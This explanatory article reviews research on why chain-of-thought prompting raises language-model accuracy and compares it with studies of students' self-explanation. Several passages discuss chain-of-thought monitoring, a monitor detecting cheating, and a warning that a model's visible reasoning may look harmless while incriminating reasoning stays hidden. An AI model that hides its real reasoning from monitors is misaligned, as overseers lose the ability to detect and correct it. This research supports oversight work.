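# Why prompting for explanations improves model performance and when the gains are illusory

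## How an explanation could improve an answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. People can ask a model for an answer alone, or ask it to first write out its working, which is called a *chain of thought*. Models answer many questions more accurately after writing one, especially in mathematics and logic. Students who explain material to themselves also tend to learn more from it. In both cases nobody has supplied new information, so the source of the improvement is not obvious. The cause matters for more than test scores, because developers such as OpenAI now monitor their models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

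*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the effect with a problem that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. A model that answered directly gave 27. When it wrote out the steps, it calculated 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

### From one token to the next

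Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model produces each token in one forward pass. The text so far goes through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below, and the top of the stack gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and starts another pass. Everything the model writes therefore becomes part of its input, along with the user's question.

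A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute in one pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. A result computed near the top can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat the written text as a form of working memory.

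In the apples example, a model that answers directly has to finish the subtraction and then the addition within its stack of layers before it writes a digit. A model that writes "3" first can start the addition at the bottom layer, with the 3 already in its input. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these mechanisms, reports that models can complete some chains of steps without writing them out, but that the number of layers limits the length of these chains, which has been proved for some classes of problem. The survey also describes components called iteration heads, which attend to the step the model wrote most recently. In a counting task, such a component attends to "Step 4" while the model writes "Step 5".

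### Three requests that people confuse

"Explain your answer" can mean several things, and experiments on one of them say little about the others.

A user can ask the model to reason before answering, as in the apple problem, or to answer first and then justify the answer. In the second case, the explanation cannot have affected the answer, because each token depends only on the tokens before it. Wei and colleagues chose the term "chain of thought" partly to mark this difference, since what researchers usually call an explanation comes after the answer. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) reproduces an exchange in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, was asked whether 420 is 60% of 700. The model's first answer was no. It then multiplied 0.60 by 700, got 420, and withdrew that answer. The explanation would therefore appear to help if an examiner graded the last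 line, but not if the examiner graded the first word.

The remaining request is to study examples that contain explanations. A researcher puts a few solved problems, with their reasoning, before the question. Someone else wrote these explanations, and they concern other problems. In practice models imitate the pattern and write out reasoning of their own, though they could in principle read the examples and reply with only a number. The method of Wei and colleagues relied on this imitation. Their examples showed the working first and the answer last, so the model both studied explanations and reasoned before answering. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) separated the two by dropping the examples and adding one sentence after the question: "Let's think step by step."

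### The results of 2022

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and compared them with examples that gave only answers. Their main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several steps. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), solved 17.9% of the problems with the answer-only examples and 56.9% with the worked ones. The previous best was 55%, from a model trained for the task and a second system that checked its solutions.

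Kojima and colleagues worked mostly with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and called the model twice for each question. In the first call, the model wrote its reasoning. In the second, they gave it a prompt containing the question, followed by its own reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model then completed.

The table gives some results from both groups. The gain is accuracy with an explanation minus accuracy with a direct answer, in percentage points.

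| Test | Model | Prompt for the steps | Direct (%) | With steps (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (several steps) | PaLM, 540 billion | Eight worked examples | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3, 175 billion | Eight worked examples | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| GSM8K | PaLM, 8 billion | Eight worked examples | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| SingleOp (one step) | PaLM, 540 billion | Eight worked examples | 94.1 | 94.1 | 0.0 |
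| MultiArith (several steps) | GPT-3 | One added sentence | 17.7 | 78.7 | +61.0 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3 | One added sentence | 10.4 | 40.7 | +30.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | GPT-3 | One added sentence | 68.8 | 64.6 | −4.2 |

The large gains came when large models were given problems with several steps. Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse with worked examples than without them, and wrote fluent chains of reasoning that made no sense. One-step problems left almost no room for improvement.

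These numbers come from older models that reasoned in writing only if something in the prompt led them to. Current models mostly reason by default. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off. The training differs too. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a chat model asked to think step by step must make that text as helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. Developers train a reasoning model to write a chain of thought and then an answer, and the reward depends on the answer, so training in effect searches for chains that lead to good answers.

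### Four accounts of the gain

Wang (2026) points out in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that a prompt for reasoning changes both the visible text and the amount of computation, so a rise in accuracy could have more than one cause. To separate the causes, researchers have to alter the explanation and see what happens to the answer. Wei and colleagues ran some tests of this kind on LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter Google model, which solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when answering directly and 14.3% with full written steps.

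On the content account, explanations help because their steps state intermediate results that the model then uses. For example, writing that 3 apples remain gives the model the number it needs for the addition. If this account is right and an experimenter changes the 3 to a 5 in the model's working, the model should continue from there and answer 11. Extra processing or a change of method would give no reason to expect that answer. On the content account, replacing the steps with nonsense should also remove the gain altogether.

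Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that had ended in a correct answer and found the reasoning sound in all but two. That fits the content account but doesn't prove it, since the model could write sound reasoning that played no part in producing the answer. A more telling result is that when the model wrote only an equation before answering, its accuracy on GSM8K was 5.4%, no better than when it answered directly. In one problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA's equation took a quarter of the 20 minutes instead of a quarter of the 4 points, and gave an answer of 6. When it reasoned in sentences, it worked out 5 points for the second 20 minutes and 9 in total. The steps therefore help partly by getting the model from the wording of a problem to the right calculation.

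According to the computation account, explanations help because they add tokens, and more tokens mean more forward passes before the answer, whatever the tokens are. If this were the only reason, a row of dots should help as much as an explanation of the same length. Wei and colleagues prompted LaMDA to write as many dots as there were characters in the equation that solves the problem, and accuracy stayed at 6.4%. This does not refute the account, because the equation is much shorter than an explanation in words and the model had not been trained to use dots.

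*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) cites earlier work in which meaningless filler helped models on algorithmic tasks, but only after they were specifically trained to use it.

In the cueing account, the help comes earlier, from the request or the example. Either may lead the model to use a suitable format or method it was already capable of. If so, worked examples with faulty steps should help about as much as similar-looking examples with sound steps. Pan and colleagues cite several studies in which models still reached correct answers when the reasoning in the examples was invalid, as long as the prompt kept a coherent structure.

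Kojima and colleagues compared sixteen phrases on MultiArith, where a direct answer scored 17.7%. Their usual prompt, "Let's think step by step", scored 78.7%, and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%. None of these phrases contains a fact about any problem, so the successful ones must work by getting the model to write out its reasoning. The experiment leaves open whether that reasoning helps through its content or through the extra computation. Wei and colleagues did rule out the possibility that seeing worked solutions is enough. When they put the reasoning after the answer in their examples, LaMDA scored 6.1%, so the model had to write its own reasoning before it answered.

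On the post-hoc account, the model's internal state on some tasks determines the answer before the explanation begins, so the explanation justifies the answer without making it more accurate. An experimenter who stops the model before it starts reasoning and asks for an answer should get the same answer it would have given after explaining. The lack of a gain on CommonsenseQA doesn't establish this account, because an average change of about zero can hide changes in both directions. For example, Kojima and colleagues print a question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model correctly chose a child's room when it answered directly, but when it reasoned in steps, it noted that a child's room is in a house and wrongly chose the house.

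Several of these accounts can be true at once. A phrase can cue the model to write steps, and the "3" it then writes both records a result and gives the model another forward pass. The accounts' relative importance may also differ by task. Wang expects the visible text to matter most where a task forces explicit intermediate steps, and the amount of computation to matter most in problems that involve a lot of search. For ordinary cases, Wang favours another view, that most reasoning happens in the model's hidden states and the text reports only part of it, but offers this as a working hypothesis rather than a conclusion about every task.

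### Three ways a gain can mislead

Some gains come from the choice of baseline, the direct answers that researchers compare against. Kojima and colleagues tested GPT-3 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, using two phrases to draw out the final answer. Writing out steps raised accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model was probably failing to reply "yes" or "no" at all when it scored 12.7%. Kojima and colleagues did not claim a gain in commonsense reasoning.

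A baseline can also hide a gain from explanation, because a model asked for the answer alone may reason anyway. Evaluators usually use this kind of baseline, called a requested baseline. In a forced baseline, they write the start of the answer themselves and cut the model off after a few words. Ariel and colleagues found that one commercial model gained 2.7 points on competition mathematics over the requested baseline and 16.0 points over the forced one.

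Other gains are real, but people wrongly credit them to the content of the explanation. When Kojima and colleagues gave GPT-3 worked examples about everyday knowledge before multiple-choice algebra problems, its accuracy rose from 22.4% to 31.9%. The examples didn't teach algebra, but they were also multiple-choice, and the researchers suggest that the model mainly picked up the format.

Confidence can also rise without any gain in competence. People tend to overrate how well they understand a zip or a microwave oven until they try to explain how it works, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who reads a model's fluent account of a zip may feel sure they understand the mechanism but still be unable to say what the slider does.

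### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Whether an explanation improves an answer is separate from its faithfulness, which is the degree to which it accurately describes what determined the answer. Monitorability is the degree to which a person or machine reading the reasoning can detect some property of the model's behaviour, such as cheating.

An explanation can be useful to a monitor without being fully faithful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The written reasoning omits part of what determined the answer, but a reader who knows this product can still follow the calculation. The omission would make no difference to a monitor checking whether the model had copied its result from an answer key.

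A monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's written analysis of possible security flaws in it, that model's conclusion and the reference answer. In one case the analysis blamed an overflow on stray null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text. The jury unanimously accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because every function involved stops at the same null character, so the overflow could not occur. Across 59 such cases the jury gave the right verdict 42% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have been right 53% of the time. The jury's failure doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful, since the jury only had to compare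 an analysis with a reference answer.

Researchers measure faithfulness and monitorability in different ways. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness with a predictor that sees a model's answer and reasoning on one question and has to guess its answer to a slightly altered question. The simulatability gain is how much better this predictor does than one that never saw the reasoning. To test monitorability, the experimenters introduce something that changes the model's answer, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning has to detect the influence.

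How much of a model's reasoning such a monitor can see depends partly on which of the four accounts holds. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to. If the content account holds and the task takes more steps than the model's layers can perform alone, some of the reasoning that produced the answer has to pass through the text. If the post-hoc account holds, the text may omit the real cause of the answer entirely. Korbak and colleagues also warn that even when a hard task requires written reasoning, the visible part may look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

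## Students who explain material to themselves

Psychologists have studied the effect of explanation on students since the 1980s. They call an explanation that learners produce for themselves a *self-explanation*. In early studies, the students who explained more did better, but that alone didn't show that explaining had helped them. The same problem arises with language models.

### Eight physics students

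In 1989 Michelene Chi, Miriam Bassok and three colleagues published a study of eight college students learning mechanics from a textbook. *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect* (VanLehn, Jones and Chi, 1992) reports that the students read the text and had to pass tests on it, then talked aloud while they studied worked examples, and afterwards solved problems themselves. In one example, a weight hangs from strings that meet at a knot. The printed solution lists three forces acting on the knot but doesn't explain why there are no others. A student who worked out the reason, rather than just rephrasing the line, had produced a self-explanation.

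The researchers split the students into two groups of four by their scores on the problems. *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues, 1994) reports that the more successful group averaged 82% on the later test and had produced 15.3 self-explanations per example, while the other group averaged 46% and had produced 2.8. Because the researchers grouped the students by score, the gap in scores was expected, and the finding is the gap in explanations.

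Nobody had assigned these students to explain more or less, so stronger students may have explained more and solved more problems without the explaining contributing anything. Understanding an example may also have led students to explain more, because they had more to say about it. All eight had passed the same tests on the reading, but they could still have differed a good deal in what they understood.

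VanLehn and colleagues tried to work out how explaining could cause learning. They wrote a program called Cascade, which learns from an example by deriving each line of the solution from rules it already has. When no rule produces a line, the program tries an overly general rule, and if that works, it saves a more specific version as a new rule of physics. To imitate the weaker students, the researchers had the program accept each printed line without deriving it. The program then failed to detect gaps in its rules and learned fewer new ones. It also learned fewer rules when it later solved problems, because it had no stored derivations to guide its search.

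This mechanism fits the textbook, which stated only 50–60% of the rules needed to solve the problems. Cascade shows that explaining could produce a gap like the one between the two groups, but not that it did so in these eight people.

### Prompting eighth-graders

A better test compares students who are asked to explain with students who are not. Chi and colleagues ran such a test in 1994 with 24 eighth-graders, none of whom had taken a biology course. The students read a 101-sentence passage about the human circulatory system. Fourteen explained what each sentence meant to them after reading it aloud, and the other ten read the passage twice.

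One student read that the septum divides the heart in two, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. The student described the septum as "a divider so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". The sentences hadn't mentioned mixing, so the researchers counted this as a self-explanation. About 41% of the self-explanations combined a sentence with earlier ones, and 30% combined a sentence with common sense or background knowledge.

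Besides asking the prompted students to explain the passage, the experimenter asked them at 22 places what a part of the system was for, and followed up when an explanation was vague. Based on a pilot, the researchers had the other group read the passage twice to roughly equalise the time, but the prompted students still averaged 2 hours 5 minutes and the others 1 hour 6 minutes. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, points out that students who needed longer could come back for another session, so they may also have benefited from spreading out their study.

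The students took a test before and after reading, with four types of question:

- Verbatim questions had answers in the text, for example what haemoglobin transports.
- Comprehension questions required students to combine several sentences, for example to say what moves blood up through the veins besides the valves.
- Knowledge-inference questions went beyond the text, for example why a hole in the septum would make the distribution of oxygen less efficient.
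- Health questions required students to apply what they had learned, for example to explain how a snake bite on the ankle can kill quickly if the venom paralyses muscles.

The prompted students improved by 32 percentage points overall and the others by 22. On the two harder types of question, knowledge inference and health, the prompted students improved by 22.6 points and the others by 12.5. The gap is about 10 points in both comparisons, so the prompted students must also have gained about 10 points more on the easier questions. These scores are therefore weak evidence that explaining helps with inference in particular. Chi and colleagues call the second difference more dramatic, but it is larger only relative to the control group's gain.

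The students' overall picture of the circulation is better evidence of deeper understanding. Blood makes two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body, but many students began by thinking it makes a single loop from the heart to the body and back. Leaving out one student who had it from the start, eight of the 14 prompted students ended with the most accurate two-loop picture, compared with two of nine in the other group.

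Chi and colleagues also compared students within the prompted group. The four who explained most produced 87 self-explanations on average, and four who explained little produced 29. The researchers left out the two students who explained least, because one had an unusual achievement score and the other had none. The high explainers improved by 38 points and the low explainers by 27, a difference that just missed statistical significance. On the harder questions, they improved by 33 and 17 points, a significant difference. All four high explainers reached the most accurate picture of the circulation, but only one of the low explainers did. Students could look back at the passage during the test, and on average the low explainers did so for 11 of the 54 questions and the high explainers for 2.

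This comparison has the same weakness as the physics study, because the students determined how much they explained. The high explainers also talked more in general. With four students in each group, it is hard to tell whether the inferences mattered or just the amount of talking. The content and computation accounts of language models differ on roughly the same question.

A sample of 24 students is enough to support the claim that they learned more from this kind of prompting, with its extra questions and extra hour, than from rereading. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for scores on a standard achievement test, although they don't rule out some role for ability. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. The students were volunteers from one school who read one passage, and the experiment can't separate the effect of explaining from the effect of the extra time.

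### What larger collections of experiments show

A 2018 meta-analysis by Bisra and four colleagues combined 69 comparisons involving 5,917 learners. Each compared a group told to explain the material to themselves with a group that was not. The average effect was *g* = 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.65).

Researchers calculate *g* by dividing the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. They then apply a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of 0.55 means a difference of 5.5 points. If scores are normally distributed, the average student in the prompted group would do better than about 71% of the comparison group.

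The effect varied a lot, partly because of what the comparison group did. When that group got no additional help, *g* was 0.67. It was 0.35 when the group read explanations written by the researchers, and 0.30 when they used another study technique. In the 16 comparisons where the self-explainers were known to have spent longer on the task, *g* was 0.72, against 0.41 in the five where the times were equal. That difference could be due to chance, and most studies didn't report the times. Still, the average of 0.55 probably overstates the benefit of explaining over a good alternative use of the same time.

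Bisra also grouped the experiments by what researchers asked students to explain:

| What students had to do | *g* | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next step and say why | 1.37 | 1 |
| Define or elaborate a concept | 0.87 | 13 |
| Give several types of explanation | 0.70 | 8 |
| Explain a part of the material, such as a paragraph | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify someone else's choice | 0.43 | 8 |
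| Justify a choice or decision | 0.42 | 20 |
| Give another type of explanation | 0.32 | 4 |
| Explain their own planning or performance | 0.19 | 3 |

The top row is based on a single experiment. Among the remaining types, Bisra's pairwise comparisons found a reliable difference only between explaining a concept and explaining one's own planning or performance. The order of the other rows is at most a hint about which prompts work best.

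Students may benefit from self-explanation because their explanations contain information missing from the lesson, an idea researchers call the coverage hypothesis. If so, they should learn just as much by reading the same information. The advantage of self-explanation over ready-made explanations (*g* = 0.35) suggests that producing the explanation also helps, but this estimate comes from only six comparisons. In mathematics, *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin, 2017) cites several studies in which students learned about as much from explanations that others had written.

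Experiments on the equal sign further support the coverage hypothesis. Many children think the sign means "get the total", so they solve 5 + 3 + 7 = 5 + __ by adding all the numbers or only those on the left. Rittle-Johnson (2006) asked some children to explain why a right answer was right and a common wrong answer was wrong. These children got better at solving such problems, including unfamiliar ones, and were still better two weeks later, but they did not improve more than other children on a separate test of the concept. In two later studies, children first had a lesson on what the equal sign means, and asking them to explain then made no difference on any measure. The lesson may have taught them what they would otherwise have worked out by explaining.

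*Is Self-Explanation Worth the Time?* (McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson, 2012) used the same kind of problem to compare self-explanation with extra practice that took the same amount of time. The children who explained did modestly better, and only on some parts of the test.

### Delayed tests and classrooms

Rittle-Johnson and colleagues combined 26 published experiments on mathematics. They separated tests on the same day from tests a week to a month later. The effects in this table are on the same scale as *g*:

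| What the test measured | Same day | After a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Solving familiar kinds of problem | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Understanding concepts | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Adapting a method to new kinds of problem | 0.46 | 0.32 |

All three effects were statistically significant on same-day tests, but only the last was significant after a delay. Only nine experiments included a delayed test, so a lasting benefit could have gone undetected. Ryan and Koppenhofer (2022) found a similar pattern in undergraduate statistics, where self-explaining helped students acquire the material but not retain it.

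Evidence from classrooms is also limited. Only seven of the experiments took place in classrooms, and four of those used computer tutoring systems. The effect was 0.38 on same-day tests of familiar problems, which was not statistically significant, and 0.15 on concepts. In a laboratory, an experimenter sits with the student and waits for an explanation, but a student working alone may put little effort into writing one.

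Rittle-Johnson and colleagues did not find smaller effects in experiments that controlled for time, which they take as a sign that explaining does more than prolong study. But many studies didn't report how long students spent, so the reviewers had to infer from the design whether the times were comparable. However, *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* found that worked examples helped less when researchers paired them with self-explanation prompts. This comparison was between studies, which may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason not to add such prompts to every lesson.

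### Explaining right answers and wrong ones

Explaining material helps students more when the material is correct. In 1995 the psychologist Robert Siegler published an experiment on five-year-olds' understanding of number. All the children tried to solve each problem and learned whether they were right. One group explained the correct solution, another explained their own solution before hearing whether it was right, and a third explained nothing. The children who explained correct solutions later solved substantially more problems than the others. Those who explained their own solutions were often justifying mistakes, and they did no better than those who explained nothing.

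Explaining one's own ideas can even do harm. In a 2009 study by Kuhn and Katz, middle-school students predicted the outcomes of a scientific experiment. Some also had to explain why they expected each variable to matter or not, and their expectations were often mistaken. These students were later worse at basing their claims on evidence than students who had only made predictions. Explaining probably drew their attention to the theories they already held and away from evidence against them.

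Students can benefit from explaining their own choices when those choices are mostly right. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, high-school boys gave a reason for each move as they solved fairly easy problems. They later did better on harder problems than boys who had solved the easy ones without giving reasons.

Chi and colleagues take a more favourable view of mistakes. About a quarter of the self-explanations in both the physics and the biology study were wrong, and the main results were the same when the researchers left these out. They suggest that a wrong explanation can be useful, because a student who has put a false idea into words may notice when a later sentence contradicts it, and then correct it. One boy believed that blood goes straight from the lungs to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart, he explained that the heart must pump it a second time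 before the body receives it.

Leaving out the wrong explanations doesn't show that they helped, though. The high explainers averaged 61 correct explanations out of 87, and the low explainers 14 out of 29, so roughly half of the low explainers' explanations were wrong, compared with less than a third of the high explainers'. Since the students who learned more explained both more often and more accurately, we can't tell from these figures what the errors contributed. The boy also had his misconception before the lesson, so his example shows how explaining can expose an old error more than it shows how a new one helps.

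These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish explaining correct material wrongly from explaining a wrong answer. Chi's students explained a textbook that kept giving them accurate information. Siegler's children defended an answer, and the feedback that followed wasn't enough to give them an advantage. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that people often fail to resolve contradictions, but they expect explanation to work best in small pieces, where a conflict concerns one detail and a student can fix it without giving up an entire theory. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues recommend that teachers have students explain correct answers and why common mistakes are wrong.

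A language model that reasons before answering is usually closer to the children who explained their own solutions, because it explains its own work and gets no feedback on whether a step is right before taking the next.

### Students who explain without a prompt

Students in a control group may silently explain things to themselves. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues therefore stress that these experiments mainly measure the effect of *prompting* students to explain, not the difference between students who explain and students who don't.

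In the experiment on the circulatory system, everyone in the prompted group who drew many diagrams was a high explainer. Two of the ten students who read the passage twice without prompts also drew many diagrams (21 and 17), and Chi and colleagues think these two were probably explaining silently. If so, the difference between the groups understates the effect of explaining.

Students may also respond to a prompt without really explaining. In Bisra's collection, 21 of the 69 comparisons came from studies that hadn't verified that students' responses were self-explanations. The average effect in those comparisons was 0.41, compared with 0.61 where researchers had examined what students said, but the difference was not statistically significant. A prompt could also help in ways that have little to do with explanation, such as making students read more slowly.

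The same prompt may therefore affect people differently, depending on what they do without it. Six studies from East Asia had an average effect of 1.19, more than twice the average for North American studies. Bisra suggests that East Asian students may be less likely to explain spontaneously and so have more to gain from a prompt. But almost all of the East Asian studies involved reading texts and used comparisons that tend to give large effects, and this may fully account for the difference.

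Researchers cannot stop a student from thinking about what they have read. Those who test language models have a similar difficulty with requested baselines, but they can use a forced baseline instead.

### How thinking can teach

People can learn by explaining something to themselves, even though the explanation comes from what they already have. Lombrozo treats this as part of a general puzzle about "learning by thinking", which also includes reasoning, making comparisons and imagining how something would move. She answers that people can have information without having it in a form they can use. Someone may know that today is Wednesday, and that they shouldn't park in a certain lot on Wednesdays, but still drive there because they haven't put the two facts together. Putting them together gives the driver a conclusion to act on without adding any information from outside.

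The form of the information also matters. It is hard to tell at a glance whether a long Roman numeral is even, but easy once it is written in Arabic numerals. Lombrozo argues that explaining can similarly turn knowledge into a form that other mental processes can use. Both groups of students in the circulation experiment had the same outside source, the text, but they used it differently.

Lombrozo distinguishes corrective from generative learning. In corrective learning, people discover a flaw in what they think, as when someone tries to explain how a zip works and finds that they can't. In one experiment she describes, people evaluated arguments without knowing that they had made some of them earlier in the study. They rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time. In generative learning, people form an idea they didn't have before. For example, people who explain why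 items belong to a category are more likely to find a broad pattern, though they may overlook exceptions to it.

A new idea may be false, but it can be useful even if it misdescribes why the learner acted. Lombrozo gives the example of a child who checks inside their shoes before putting them on, only because a parent does. When someone asks why, the child says that there might be spiders. If others in the community check their shoes because of spiders, the child has learned something true by giving an inaccurate explanation of their own behaviour.

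Lombrozo sees the same kind of learning in language models that reason step by step. In both cases, intermediate thoughts give the learner a more reliable way to reach a conclusion. But researchers usually test students' retention by giving them new problems after they have finished explaining, sometimes weeks later, whereas they usually score a model on the answer at the end of the same piece of text. Writing that text doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model retains nothing from it if the next question comes without it. Testing students the same way would mean giving an exam in which some could write out their working and others had to answer at once.

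For a model, the nearest equivalent of a student's learning is training, which does change its parameters. Lombrozo describes an experiment with artificial agents that learned by trial and error, some of which also learned to predict explanations of the solutions to their tasks. On tasks involving relations and causes, the agents that predicted explanations did better than those that learned without explanations and those that received the explanations as input. They were also less likely to rely on superficial features.

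## Models that explain without being asked

Language models often explain their reasoning even when an evaluator asks only for an answer. Unlike students' silent explanations, these are written out, so researchers can count how often they occur.

Unrequested explanations can badly distort a comparison between prompts. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's model family, on GSM8K with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. They used one prompt that told the model to "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" and another that told it to think step by step.

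| Model | Replies with nothing but an answer (%) | Accuracy, answer-only prompt (%) | Accuracy, step-by-step prompt (%) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.0 | 90.0 | 90.1 | +0.1 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 93.2 | 44.4 | 94.2 | +49.8 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | 0.5 | 96.2 | 95.6 | −0.6 |

The smallest and largest models almost never followed the answer-only instruction. They nearly always reasoned under both prompts, so their equal scores in the table don't show whether reasoning helps them. The middle model usually followed the instruction and got less than half the problems right, and it scored 50 points higher when prompted to reason.

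### Forcing a direct answer

Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons between chain of thought and a direct answer, and found that only four kept the model from reasoning when it answered directly. In the other 16, researchers asked for the final answer, showed examples with answers alone or just posed the question, so the model could still reason in its reply.

To measure the effect of this, they tested 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with up to 35 billion parameters. They used three main benchmarks (standard sets of questions): GSM8K, MATH-500 (competition mathematics problems), and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). They held back a fourth, HotpotQA, until they had finished the other analyses. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

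Each model answered every question under three conditions: chain of thought, a requested baseline and a forced baseline. Both baselines asked for the final answer without any working. In the forced baseline, the researchers also opened the answer box in the model's reply and allowed only 16 more tokens. They repeated all three conditions with 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, because small differences in wording and layout can affect accuracy.

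In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to find what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. The correct answer is 3/2. When the researchers requested only the answer, a Qwen model replied in 84 tokens, first explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal and then giving 3/2. When they forced an answer, the model wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong.

### How often models reasoned anyway

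Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. A model's *w* is the share of its requested answers that are long. On average, *w* was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, but on GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. The researchers used another language model to check 2,525 requested answers for at least one step towards the answer that the question hadn't already stated, such as a calculation. This judge was not given the correct answers or the name of the model that had written each response. It found a step in 63% of long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of short answers. Most long answers without a step only added text, for example by restating the question. Two people labelled 150 of the same answers,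 and the judge agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

So *w* is an upper limit on how often a model reasons. In mathematics, a bit under 30% of requested answers contained reasoning.

The long answers were also more accurate, with 38.0% correct on MATH-500. On the same questions, the same models scored 17.7% when forced to answer directly and 46.9% with chain of thought. Short requested answers were slightly less accurate than forced ones, at 24.3% against 27.9%.

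Better evidence that the reasoning raised accuracy comes from an experiment that changed only the sentence requesting the final answer, using four versions on GSM8K and MATH-500. Between versions, *w* varied by at least 0.2 for 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500, and requested accuracy rose with *w* for all of them. Forced accuracy stayed flat because the models had no room to reason under any version. On GSM8K, average requested accuracy exceeded forced accuracy by 6.8 to 17.8 points, depending on the version. Rephrasing one sentence could therefore change the measured gain by around 10 points.

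Every GSM8K answer was long when the prompt gave no instruction about showing working, and a third were still long when it said "Do not show any working under any circumstances".

How often a model reasons also depends on the kind of answer the question calls for. Lei and colleagues tested six models with their reasoning modes off or, in one case, at the minimum setting. Without any request for brevity, the models wrote at least one inferential step for 5% of yes-or-no questions, 46% of multiple-choice questions and nearly all open-ended ones. Telling the models to answer without reasoning reduced these figures to 0.1%, 5% and 62%.

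The open-ended questions were all mathematical and the yes-or-no questions were not, which could explain the difference. Lei and colleagues therefore wrote the same numerical questions in all three forms and gave them to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It replied with only an answer 62.5% of the time when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer, 10.5% when it chose from a list, and never when it had to produce the number itself.

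Switching off a reasoning mode does not reliably stop a model from reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) switched off the mode in three Qwen3 models and gave them hard mathematics and science questions. A judge model found reasoning in 92–100% of the answers. However, the one prompt printed in full in the paper also asks the model to reason step by step. The result therefore shows that the switch has little effect, but it does not show that models ignore requests for a bare answer.

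### Correcting the gain

Ariel and colleagues found a simple way to estimate how much spontaneous reasoning hides. Let *C* be a model's accuracy with chain of thought, *F* its forced accuracy and *R* its requested accuracy. Suppose that its long requested answers are as accurate as its chain-of-thought answers, and its short ones as accurate as its forced answers. Then

*R* = *wC* + (1 − *w*)*F*

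and the gain over the requested baseline is

*C* − *R* = (1 − *w*)(*C* − *F*).

The right-hand side is the *corrected gain*. Calculating it requires only the gain over the forced baseline and the lengths of the requested answers.

The researchers tried this on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, with its reasoning mode off. They gave it 398 MATH-500 questions with numerical answers under eight templates. Chain of thought raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over the forced baseline but only 2.7 over the requested one. Since 79% of its requested answers were long, the corrected gain is 16.0 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 3.4 points, which is within the measured gain's 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9. The model therefore appeared to benefit little from reasoning mainly because it was already reasoning.

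Qwen4-Max also answered 100 questions from each benchmark under all 24 templates. The researchers calculated the gains before rounding:

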